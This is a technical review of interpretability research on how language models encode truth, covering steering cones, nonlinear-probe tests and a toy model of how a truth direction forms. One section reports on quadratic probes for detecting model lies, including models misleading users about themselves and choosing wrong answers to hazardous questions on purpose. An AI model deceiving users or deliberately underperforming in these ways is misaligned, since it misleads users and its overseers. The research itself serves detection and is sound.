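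A later version, with 21 models, found much smaller effects on the probe. Whichever group Dies and colleagues relabelled, the median share of true statements that the new probe no longer classified as true was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicine and 8% for words. The share for individual models was almost always below 10%. The 40% figure was therefore probably an extreme case, or depended on details of the first version. The difference between invented and fictional statements was also less consistent in the later version.

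The later version reports a clearer difference when prompts presented the relabelled statements as true. When the prompt contained invented cities, models typically withdrew just over half of their earlier correct "true" judgements about real cities, compared with 17% to 27% when it contained fictional ones. Spelling doesn't seem to explain this, because invented names that imitated the letter patterns of fictional names had at least as large an effect as those that imitated real names. However, a prompt changes the activations, so this result shows how easily models change their answers, not where true and false statements lie when a model reads them alone.

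### Cones of directions that change answers

Marks and Tegmark showed that adding a single direction to a model's activations can change whether it judges a statement true or false. Yu and colleagues asked how many perpendicular directions could do this. They adapted a method that other researchers had used to study how models refuse harmful requests.

The method searches for a cone, which is the set of all positive combinations of some basis vectors v₁, …, v_k:

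λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λ_k v_k, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

With two perpendicular basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It excludes combinations with negative coefficients because every direction in it should push the model's answers the same way, and −v₁ should push them the opposite way from v₁.

Yu and colleagues used statements about cities, chemical symbols and animal classes, and instructed the models to answer "Yes" or "No" according to whether each was accurate. They trained the basis vectors by gradient descent to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

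- **Addition:** the average of −log P(Yes) on false statements after adding v to the activations.
- **Ablation:** the average of −log P(No) on true statements after removing each activation's component along v.
- **Retention:** the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original and altered next-token probabilities over 30 tokens of its replies to unrelated instructions. This is zero if the intervention has no effect.

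The basis vectors must have length one and be perpendicular to one another. Without this constraint, the search could return five nearly identical copies of one successful direction.

Single directions worked best at the final token and between 60% and 75% of the way through the layers, so Yu and colleagues searched for larger cones there. To test a cone, they drew 64 random directions from it and measured how often ablation turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. The table gives the average rates as percentages. The one-dimensional column shows the results for the difference of means.

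| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models kept rates above 90% with up to five dimensions, while the two smaller ones did much worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that additional directions in small models start to capture unrelated features. This doesn't explain why the 3B model did better with four dimensions than with two. Any two basis vectors of a four-dimensional cone define a two-dimensional one, so the two-dimensional search probably missed a better solution.

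The cones had little effect on unrelated behaviour. Across 200 ordinary instructions, ablation produced an average KL divergence of 0.026 to 0.045 in the four models for which Yu and colleagues report it. These figures are low partly because the training penalised this divergence and Yu and colleagues rejected any cone with a basis vector whose divergence was above 0.1.

### How one readout can produce a whole cone

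Yu and colleagues conclude that truth has a richer structure than a single direction. But several perpendicular directions can change a model's answer even if the answer depends on only one direction.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" whenever its activation is far enough along a direction u. Choose five perpendicular directions of length one, each with a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with u. Such directions exist in any space with at least five dimensions. Adding any one of them moves the activation towards "Yes", 45% as far as adding u itself would. A positive combination, rescaled to length one, has a cosine with u of

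(λ₁ + … + λ₅) / (√5 √(λ₁² + … + λ₅²))

which is never below 0.45. With a large enough push, every direction in this five-dimensional cone changes the answer, even though the model uses only u.

Ablation can work in a similar way. It removes everything along v, including what true and false statements share. If the average activation has a component of 10 units along v, ablation shifts the average by 10 units in the opposite direction. If the cosine between v and u is 0.45, that shift moves the average 4.5 units towards "No", which may be enough to change the answer.

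The direction u might not represent truth either. The training losses always target "Yes" when u is added and "No" when it is ablated. A direction that makes the model more inclined to agree would satisfy both losses, and might hardly affect replies to unrelated instructions, since few of those replies begin with "Yes" or "No". Ablation could also produce "No" by making the model less certain or preventing it from recognising a city, if the model tends to answer "No" when in doubt. Yu and colleagues allowed only two answers, so an intervention that disrupted the model more generally would still produce one or the other.

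The angles between the cone's basis vectors and the difference of means are better evidence that some cone directions do not represent truth. In Gemma-2-9B, the first basis vector had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, depending on the size of the cone. For the other basis vectors, the cosine was always within 0.00000001 of zero. These values are far closer to zero than chance would produce, so the fitting procedure almost certainly imposed them.

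Yu and colleagues infer that the other vectors capture aspects of truth that the difference of means misses. But these vectors are perpendicular to that difference, so at the layer where they computed it, true and false statements had the same average score along each vector before any intervention. A probe could not separate the statements along one of these vectors by comparing averages, although ablating the vector could still change the answer. Marks and Tegmark's direction from probable and improbable text showed a milder mismatch between separating statements and changing answers.

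Yu and colleagues suggest that the additional directions might represent related properties, such as certainty or features of a particular subject. They also say that finding several effective directions does not prove the representation is nonlinear. Adding a vector and removing a component are both linear operations, and the cone lies within a flat subspace, so these experiments do not test for curved structure.

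They checked whether the effect depended on particular answer words. Changing "Yes" and "No" to "true" and "false" made no significant difference. When they let the models answer freely, the replies occasionally included "Sí" or "Nein". The directions therefore affect something more general than one English word, but that could still be agreement with the statement in the prompt. Asking whether each statement is false would distinguish agreement from truth. The correct answer for a false statement would then be "Yes", so a direction that made the model treat the statement as true should push it towards "No", while a direction for agreement should still push it towards "Yes".

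## Tests for curved or nonlinear encoding

Most of the truth directions described so far come from linear probes, which can detect only signals that a flat boundary can separate. A model could also encode truth nonlinearly, in a way these probes would miss. Researchers have looked for nonlinear encoding by counting the dimensions that a truth signal occupies and by training classifiers with curved boundaries on the same activations. They have found little evidence of it, although several of the tests would have missed even a strong nonlinear signal.

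### Equal averages, unequal spread

Suppose true and false statements are both normally distributed around 0 along some coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 for true statements and 3 for false ones. False statements then tend to lie farther from 0 in both directions. A linear rule can only rank statements from one end of the coordinate to the other, so its AUROC is 0.5. Ranking them by distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.80.

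This figure is the probability that a random false statement lies farther from zero than a random true one. Let x be the true statement's coordinate and y one third of the false statement's. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so the point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The false statement lies farther from zero if 3|y| > |x|, which means the point is within arctan 3, or 71.6 degrees, of the y-axis. The largest possible angle is 90 degrees, so the probability is 71.6/90, or 0.795.

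With two independent coordinates of this kind, the AUROC rises to 0.90, and with ten it exceeds 0.99. Truth could therefore be almost perfectly readable from an activation while every linear probe performed at chance. The same would happen if a model stored a proposition's truth value and the presence of "not" without combining them. Quadratic probes are worth trying partly because they use squares and products of coordinates, which would reveal both codes.

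### Curved surfaces and flat boundaries

Activations can lie on a curved surface even when the boundary between true and false is flat. For example, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because an angle is enough to locate any point on it, although drawing it takes two coordinates. If the upper half of the circle is true and the lower half false, a horizontal line separates them perfectly. If the four quadrants of the same circle alternate between true and false, the two classes have the same average and no line separates them, but the sign of the product of the two coordinates does.

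Cho and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of activations and the number of dimensions needed to classify them. They ran 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, on correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

Their estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on how quickly an activation gains neighbours with distance. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a sheet and eight times as many in a solid. If the k nearest neighbours are at distances T₁ < … < T_k, the estimate for that point is

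1 / [average of ln(T_k / T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1]

Averaged over all points, it was between 20 and 55 in early layers and between 8 and 12 at the layer where a probe predicted correctness most accurately.

For classification, they used partial least squares (PLS), which builds up a set of directions along which the activations vary together with the labels. They trained a linear probe on the first direction, then on the first two, and so on up to 32. The table gives AUROCs for five of the models:

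| Model | 1 direction | 3 | 8 | 32 | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.830 | 0.751 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 2 |

Every model did best with 2 to 8 directions, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal has this many dimensions. But a linear probe reduces its input to one score, however many directions it receives. With two classes, the first PLS direction is the difference of means, and the others are perpendicular to it. Correct and incorrect answers have the same average along these other directions in the training data, so the extra directions can improve a linear probe only by cancelling noise. In the earlier example where the best probe pointed along (1, −0.9),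 PLS would need two directions even though true and false statements differed along only one.

Beyond some point, extra directions mostly fit chance patterns in the training data, so the best number of directions also depends on the dataset and the procedure. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the best number was 5 in the main analysis and 12 in a repeat with slightly different settings. On SciQ, a set of science questions, one direction scored 0.963 and three, the best number, scored 0.967.

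Cho and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions matter when intervening on a model's activations. They learned a set of directions so that swapping the positions of a correct and an incorrect answer along them would reverse the predicted correctness. In the five models they tested, this worked best with 1 to 5 directions. Five directions were therefore enough, but one might also have been enough.

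### Classifiers with curved boundaries

If the boundary between correct and incorrect answers bends, a classifier that can follow the bend should do better than a linear one. Cho and colleagues compared several classifiers on the first eight PLS directions. Averaged over nine models, their AUROCs were:

| Classifier | Boundary | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class average | flat | 0.852 |
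| Logistic regression | flat | 0.845 |
| Vote among nearest neighbours | can bend | 0.834 |
| Support vector machine with a kernel | can bend | 0.831 |
| Nearest convex hull (the tightest flat-sided envelope around each class) | can bend | 0.810 |

The paper describes all the classifiers as within 0.02 of the linear probe, but the convex hull method was up to 0.05 lower. None of the averages suggests that a curved boundary helps. On Qwen2-7B, a rule that gave each class its own spread as well as its own average reached 0.921, compared with 0.910 for logistic regression. But the results varied by about 0.04 between splits of the data, so this difference is too small to mean much. Representing each class by two or three clusters instead of one lowered the AUROC to 0.886 and 0.897, so there was no sign that either class consists of separate clumps.

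The main weakness of these comparisons is that they used only the PLS directions. PLS selects directions that vary with the labels, so it would tend to discard a coordinate on which both classes have the same average, like the one in the opening example, before any classifier could use it. The results therefore show only that the boundary is nearly flat within a space chosen to suit linear probes.

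One cruder measure was the length of the whole activation, or its distance from the origin. Its AUROC was 0.51 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.62 in Mistral-7B. The last two figures could reflect a weak difference in spread. But Llama and Mistral models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so they could hardly use its length directly.

Earlier, in 2024, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang proposed predicting truthfulness from local intrinsic dimension, the neighbour-based estimate for a single activation rather than the average over many. This could work even if true and false text had the same average activation, as long as one came from regions where the surface has more dimensions.

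Cho and colleagues re-tested the 2024 dimension-based method on TruthfulQA with 20 neighbours per point. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 in nine models, compared with 0.78 to 0.94 for distance to the class averages. It scored this low even though they had used the full dataset to decide whether a high or a low dimension should count as correct, which gave it an advantage. However, the re-test used answers supplied by the dataset, while the 2024 work studied text that models had generated themselves, so the method may still have some value for generated text.

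### The shift between averages and the remainder

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much of the signal lies along the difference of means. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues, HaluEval and FaithDial. The datasets contain between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, each a supplied text that is either factual or hallucinated (plausible but made up). The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

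| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Score along the difference of means | 0.834 |
| The same direction and four others | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant with a stabilised covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Classifier trained after removing the difference of means | 0.499 |

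Lee and colleagues' experiment can't rule out a nonlinear signal. They treat the fall to 0.499 as direct evidence that detection requires the difference of means, but removing that difference always makes a linear classifier fail, and they appear to have tested only linear classifiers on the remaining activations. If those activations contained the coordinate from the opening example, a curved classifier could still reach 0.80.

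The gap between the difference of means (0.834) and the full linear probe (0.952) is not evidence of curvature either, because both are linear rules. The stabilised discriminant closes 73% of that gap by tilting the difference of means to cancel noise, much like the intermediate directions that Sadeghi and Becker studied. Most of what the full probe adds is therefore ordinary covariance adjustment.

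Lee and colleagues also checked whether the two classes differ in spread. For each class in TruthfulQA, they computed the variances along its 20 largest principal components. The two lists of variances had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the classes differ in position but not in covariance. This check would miss the difference in the opening example, because tripling every standard deviation multiplies every variance by nine and leaves the correlation at 1.

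It would also miss a difference in orientation. Suppose true statements have standard deviations of 3 and 1 along two axes, false ones have 1 and 3, and both classes average zero on each axis. The two lists of variances are then identical, but a rule based on which coordinate is larger in absolute value would classify 80% of statements correctly.

The neural network's results are much better evidence. The network received the complete activations, so it could in principle have learned a rule based on spread, and it had thousands of training examples. Its AUROC was within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression's in all nine cases. Any nonlinear signal in these activations therefore either duplicates the linear one or is too difficult for a network of this size to learn from the available data.

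The finding may hold only for supplied text. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues took the difference-of-means direction from supplied TruthfulQA answers and applied it to 817 answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, and the cosine between this direction and the one for generated answers was −0.095. They also cite a study by Liang and Wang in which multilayer probes outperformed linear ones at detecting hallucinated tokens in free-form text.

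### Seven attempts to find a second coordinate

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* describes seven attempts to disprove its claim that truth is one-dimensional on facts a model knows. All use Qwen2.5-1.5B and compare other measures with position along one axis, the top singular direction of the differences between paired true and false statements. The data are 45 pairs of common facts, 250 pairs from CounterFact (a set of facts with false alternatives), and harder material including TruthfulQA.

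| Possible source of extra signal | Result | Single axis |
|---|---|---|
| Angle in the plane of the top two singular directions | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Positions along the axis at every layer | 0.923 | 0.938 |
| Position and distance from the centre at every layer, hard data | 0.642 | 0.627 |
| A separate probe for every layer, hard data | 0.646 | 0.627 |
| Angle alone, on CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.504, 0.584 | 0.795, 0.656 |
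| Distance from the centre alone, on the same sets | 0.560, 0.558 | 0.795, 0.656 |
| Separate clusters in three dimensions | centres about half as far apart as the points are spread out | – |

The distance test most closely resembles the opening example, and it found almost nothing. But the three tests that combine layers concern depth rather than curvature, and the other four examine at most three of the 1,536 directions.

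The samples are also small. An AUROC near 0.94 from 45 pairs has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and one near 0.63 from 250 pairs has a standard error of about 0.025, so the tests could detect a strong second coordinate but not a modest one. One independent researcher ran the seven tests, and the preprint doesn't report all of them for a second model.

A full linear probe scored 0.989 against the single axis's 0.938 on the common facts, and 0.841 against 0.638 on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA. The preprint interprets this gap as a measure of dimensionality and suggests that truth spreads over more directions when a model hasn't learned the facts. However, the full probe also uses only one direction, so the gap shows that some single direction works better than the top singular direction. Covariance adjustment could again account for much of the gap. Across 14 models on CounterFact,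 the gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.150.

The gap also depends on which token's activation researchers read. In the preprint, removing the full stop after each statement reduced the average gap over six models from 0.094 to 0.016. The last token is then the answer word, where truth can look more one-dimensional than it does at the full stop.

### Multilayer and quadratic probes

Most other comparisons of linear and multilayer probes have found that the two perform about equally well, as Haller and colleagues found on simple statements. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) compared them on medical exam questions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each question with a correct or an incorrect answer, asked the model whether the answer was right, and probed the activation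 at the end of the prompt. A network with 128 hidden units did not meaningfully improve on logistic regression, and the difference of means did about as well as both.

The design favours the linear probe in two ways. Mishra and colleagues tested the network at the layer where the linear probe had worked best, so they would have missed a nonlinear signal that was strongest elsewhere. They also had only 800 training statements. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so the linear probe has 4,096 weights, while the network's first layer alone has 524,288. The network could easily memorise the training set, which they tried to prevent by penalising large weights and stopping the training early. With so few examples, a network might fail to learn a curved boundary even if one exists, and so do no better than a linear probe.

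The strength of the penalty can also determine which probe scores higher. In the instruction-tuned versions of their three models, Lee and colleagues obtained 0.935 for logistic regression with a weak penalty and 0.957 with a strong one. The neural network's score of 0.950 suggests useful curvature when compared with the weakly penalized probe, but it is slightly below that of the strongly penalized one. A small advantage for a nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence of curvature unless researchers have tuned the linear probe equally well.

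Quadratic probes are a compromise between the two. They give a score of

w·x + xᵀWx + b

where the matrix W assigns weights to the squares and products of coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions there are about 8.4 million of these, so researchers usually restrict W to a form with far fewer adjustable numbers. Such a probe could find both the difference in spread and the alternating quarters of the circle.

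Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used quadratic probes to detect deceptive replies. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection that covers fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four quite different kinds of lie, reading Mistral-Small-24B at about 20% and 66% of its depth and Gemma-2-27B at about 67%. Each cell gives the AUROC of the linear probe, followed by that of the quadratic one:

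| Kind of lie | Mistral, 20% | Mistral, 66% | Gemma, 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.69 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40, 0.47 | 0.56, 0.38 | 0.51, 0.48 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.38 | 0.48, 0.51 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.35, 0.54 |

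The quadratic probe scored higher in six of the twelve comparisons, but only one of those scores, 0.69, was clearly above chance. Its largest apparent gain was from 0.35, a partly reversed ranking, to 0.54, an almost uninformative one.

These results are better evidence about transfer than about curvature, because the training lies differed so much from the test lies. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a new linear probe within each test set, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the previous reply had been deceptive. At the deeper layer of Mistral, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00, so there was a strong linear signal at that position even for the lies that the transferred probes ranked in reverse.

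### From a probe's shape to the model's

A nonlinear probe can also succeed without any nonlinear representation of truth. Consider these four average activations:

| Topic | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | (−5, 1) | (−5, −1) |
| Arithmetic | (5, −1) | (5, 1) |

Within each topic, a single direction perfectly separates true statements from false ones, but the two topics' directions are opposite. Across both topics, true and false statements have the same average activation, so a linear probe stays at chance. The product of the coordinates is −5 for every true statement and 5 for every false one, so a quadratic probe is perfect. It has only learned to identify the topic and apply a separate linear rule to each. Neither rule would help with a third topic, such as biology, if the model represented truth there along another axis. A nonlinear probe's advantage on a mixture of topics is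 therefore convincing evidence of a general curved code only if the advantage persists on topics left out of training.

When linear and nonlinear probes perform equally well, the model may still not use the direction that the linear probe found. A later layer could respond only when a truth score passes some threshold, for instance, or use another feature that happens to agree with truth. Work on arithmetic shows how far apart readability and use can be. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied quantities such as carries and units digits in two-digit sums and products. Using three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, they asked four questions about each quantity:

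- Can a linear method decode it from the activations?
- Do the activations form a recognisable shape, such as a circle or a helix?
- Does the shape belong to this quantity or to a related one? (The last digit of 23 × 17, for example, follows from 3 × 7 = 21.)
- Does altering the activations within the shape's directions change the model's output?

The linear method could decode the quantity in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity. In all 338 cases where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was curved, either a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the value. A linear method can therefore read a quantity even when its encoding is curved. Kumar and colleagues could check whether a shape belonged to the quantity itself in 1,330 cases, and only 46 of these passed all four tests. Their thresholds were strict, so the true share may be higher.

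Curvature of this kind is harder to test for in truth than in digits. The average activations for the ten digits can form a circle, but true and false statements give only two averages, and two points always lie on a line. To test whether a model arranges truth along a curve, researchers would need to measure the average activation at several levels of a graded quantity, such as the model's confidence in each statement.

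## A small model in which a truth direction forms during training

Language models are trained to predict the next token, without labels for which sentences are true, so it isn't obvious why their activations should separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed a reason and built a transformer small enough to show how the separation could form.

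### Why tracking reliability helps prediction

Their explanation is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore adjust its predictions for the second.

A simple case shows how much tracking reliability can reduce the loss. Suppose every text makes two factual claims, each with 100 possible endings. Half the texts are reliable and give the correct ending both times, and the other half pick both endings at random. A model that has memorised the facts but doesn't track reliability should give the correct second ending a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 and each wrong one 0.005. Its loss on the second ending is −ln of the probability it gave to the ending that appeared, which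 averages 2.97. If reliable texts were labelled, the loss would be 0 on those and ln 100 = 4.61 on the rest, or 2.30 on average, a reduction of 0.67. In practice the model has to infer reliability from the first claim, which is also correct in 1 in 100 random texts, so the achievable reduction is about 0.64.

With many possible endings, the saving from knowing the reliability approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

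where ρ is the share of reliable texts. This is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 0.69. It falls to 0.056 when 99% of texts are reliable and 0.008 when 99.9% are.

To check whether falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled 71,274 events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if falsehoods were independent. However, the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that nobody died in a crash, the deaths would be labelled certainly false. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, which is weak evidence that false claims do.

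In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues had already suggested that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful writers. They trained small transformers on equations by four named agents, whose operators each had a true and a false meaning. In one dataset, two agents were usually right about every operator and the other two were usually wrong. In another, each agent was right about a different set of operators. Probes could predict whether a model would answer truthfully on operators they had not been trained on, but this was harder in the second dataset, where no group of agents was truthful in general.

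Every equation included the agent's name, so those models could infer reliability from the name. Ravfogel and colleagues removed such cues. In their data, the only sign that a text is unreliable is that it conflicts with what the model has memorised.

### The data and the one-layer model

Each training sequence has four tokens, x y x′ y′, such as "France Paris Egypt Cairo". The first and third are subjects, and each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. "True" here means only that an attribute is the one that usually follows its subject.

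The simplest version of the model has 20 subjects and 20 attributes, with ρ = 0.8. Every token z has an input coordinate e_z, which marks its presence, and an output coordinate u_z, which determines how likely the model is to predict it next. Three more coordinates mark the position in the sequence, making 83 in all.

Attention is fixed, so each position takes a plain average over itself and the tokens before it. Training changes only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to the average. The model adds the average to the current token's own vector, divides the result by its length (a simple form of layer normalisation), and reads its prediction from the output coordinates.

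### How the model compares a claim with its memory

After training, W has approximately this effect on a subject x and an attribute y:

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

All four coefficients are positive, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs. A subject therefore adds a prediction of its correct attribute and subtracts its own input coordinate. An attribute does the reverse, adding the input coordinate of its correct subject and subtracting the prediction of itself. (Positions contribute too, but not in a way that distinguishes true from false.)

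If every coefficient is 1, the contributions to a true and a false sequence are:

| First two tokens | From the subject | From the attribute | Squared length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | −e_France + u_Paris | e_France − u_Paris | 0 |
| France Lima | −e_France + u_Paris | e_Peru − u_Lima | 4 |

The contributions cancel for the true pair and leave four nonzero coordinates for the false pair. At the second token, averaging halves these contributions, and the model adds the token's own input coordinate and its position coordinate, each equal to 1. The squared length is then 2 for the true pair and 2 + 4 × (1/2)² = 3 for the false pair.

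At this stage, no flat boundary can separate true pairs from false ones, for the same reason as with negation. "France Paris" and "Peru Lima" together contain the same tokens as "France Lima" and "Peru Paris", so any linear score gives the two true pairs the same total as the two false pairs.

Dividing by the length makes truth linearly readable. The position coordinate is 1 in both cases beforehand, but afterwards it is 1/√2 = 0.71 for the true pair and 1/√3 = 0.58 for the false one. A threshold between these values separates them. The resulting truth direction points along a coordinate that originally recorded only the position in the sequence. (The paper's formula for the size of this gap omits the halving, which makes the gap look wider but doesn't affect the conclusion.)

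The difference in length also changes the next prediction. When the third token is "Egypt", attention adds a prediction of "Cairo". After a true first pair, with the same coefficients, "Cairo" scores 0.27 and every other attribute scores 0. After "France Lima", "Cairo" scores 0.24 and ties with the leftover prediction of "Paris". The model is less confident after a false claim, although the best prediction in that case would give all the attributes equal probability.

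For a version of the model without position coordinates, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps produce this structure in W, apart from small errors. The proof also holds when every training sequence is true, and they found that a model trained this way still separated true from false sequences.

This complicates the co-occurrence explanation. With fixed attention, the prediction of "Paris" always carries over into the prediction for "Egypt", so subtracting it once "Paris" has appeared probably helps even if all texts are reliable. Detecting falsehood would then be a side effect of removing an old prediction. When attention was trainable and every sequence was true, the model learned not to attend to the first pair, and no truth direction formed. Co-occurrence may therefore matter mainly because it makes attending to earlier claims useful for prediction.

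### Facts first, truth much later

In a second version, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights, including the embeddings and attention. This model also had one layer, but it used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 256-dimensional activations. They set ρ to 0.99 and trained on 50,000 batches of 128 sequences. During training, they repeatedly fitted a logistic regression probe to predict whether a sequence was true.

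Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute in more than 99% of true sequences, but it was just as confident in false ones. Truth became linearly readable abruptly, and only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability in false sequences, which reduced its loss on them.

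Much of the delay probably occurs because tracking reliability reduces the loss far less than memorising facts does. Memorising a fact reduces the loss on its attribute from ln 512 = 6.2 to about 0.1, whereas tracking reliability lowers it by at most 0.056. Only 1% of the sequences are false, so the model had trained on about 10,000 false sequences when the truth direction appeared. Raising ρ delayed the separation further, but it still emerged at ρ = 0.999 and failed to emerge only at ρ = 1.

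The trained model compared a claim with the memorised fact slightly differently from the simpler version. Along the main direction of variation in the embeddings, each subject was roughly the negative of its correct attribute, so the average of a true pair was close to zero. As in the simpler version, a probe for truth did no better than chance before normalisation but worked after it.

The separation depended on the size of the model. Ravfogel and colleagues report these final AUROCs at the second subject, where the model is about to predict the second attribute:

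| Facts to memorise | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

At the first attribute, where the first claim ends, the AUROC was never above 0.62. This is an important difference from most studies of real models, which read truth at the end of a statement. Depth may explain the difference, since in four of five runs with three layers, the model computed the truth signal at the first attribute and then copied it to the next subject.

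Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases when they trained more conventional transformers on simple English sentences from CounterFact. This shows that the mechanism doesn't need artificial tokens. But they again grouped true statements with true ones and false with false, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary text contains enough co-occurrence to drive the mechanism. They also trained on one type of fact at a time, such as where people work.

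### Tests in pretrained models

If models learn to track reliability from ordinary text, they should be less likely to complete a statement correctly after reading false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with sentences about the languages people speak. The model gave the correct language about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

They then added three times the difference of means at layer 11 to every activation in that layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. Moving activations along a truth direction can therefore at least partly reverse the model's response to context. But in the false examples the language doesn't match the person, and the model could imitate that pattern without tracking reliability in general. A stronger test would put false statements about geography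 before a question about languages.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two training phases in saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on web text. Each input contained four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false context (the entropy gap), and how well a probe distinguished true context from false.

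| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases, but there is little delay between them. By step 20,000, correct completions had reached about three quarters of their final level, and the AUROC had made about three quarters of its rise from 0.5. They suggest that the phases overlap because the model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The separation builds up gradually over many layers, so the large model probably uses a different or more complicated mechanism.

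The one-layer model therefore shows that next-token prediction can be enough to produce a linear truth direction, without truth labels or differences in style. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible way for the direction to form, and there is limited evidence that it forms this way in large models.

### What the explanation predicts about the geometry

If a truth direction tracks the reliability of a text, a statement's position along it should depend on the statements before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that context shifted sentences along the directions learned by probes in four models. The shift was sizeable even when the context was irrelevant to whether the sentence was true.

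A single reliability signal can't explain all the effects of context, though. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B, including one in which the assistant came to describe itself as a god. They measured how well a direction fitted to general questions separated factual from non-factual answers. For questions related to the conversation, the two kinds of answer switched sides, but for basic science they mostly stayed where they were. A signal that the whole text was unreliable would have affected both sets of questions, so the conversation seems to have changed what the model treats as correct on that subject.

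The mechanism also predicts that true and false statements will be only weakly separated when the model hasn't learned the relevant fact, because the model has no stored attribute to compare with the stated one. Haller and colleagues found that probes perform worse on unfamiliar wording, which fits this prediction if such wording makes the stored fact harder to retrieve.

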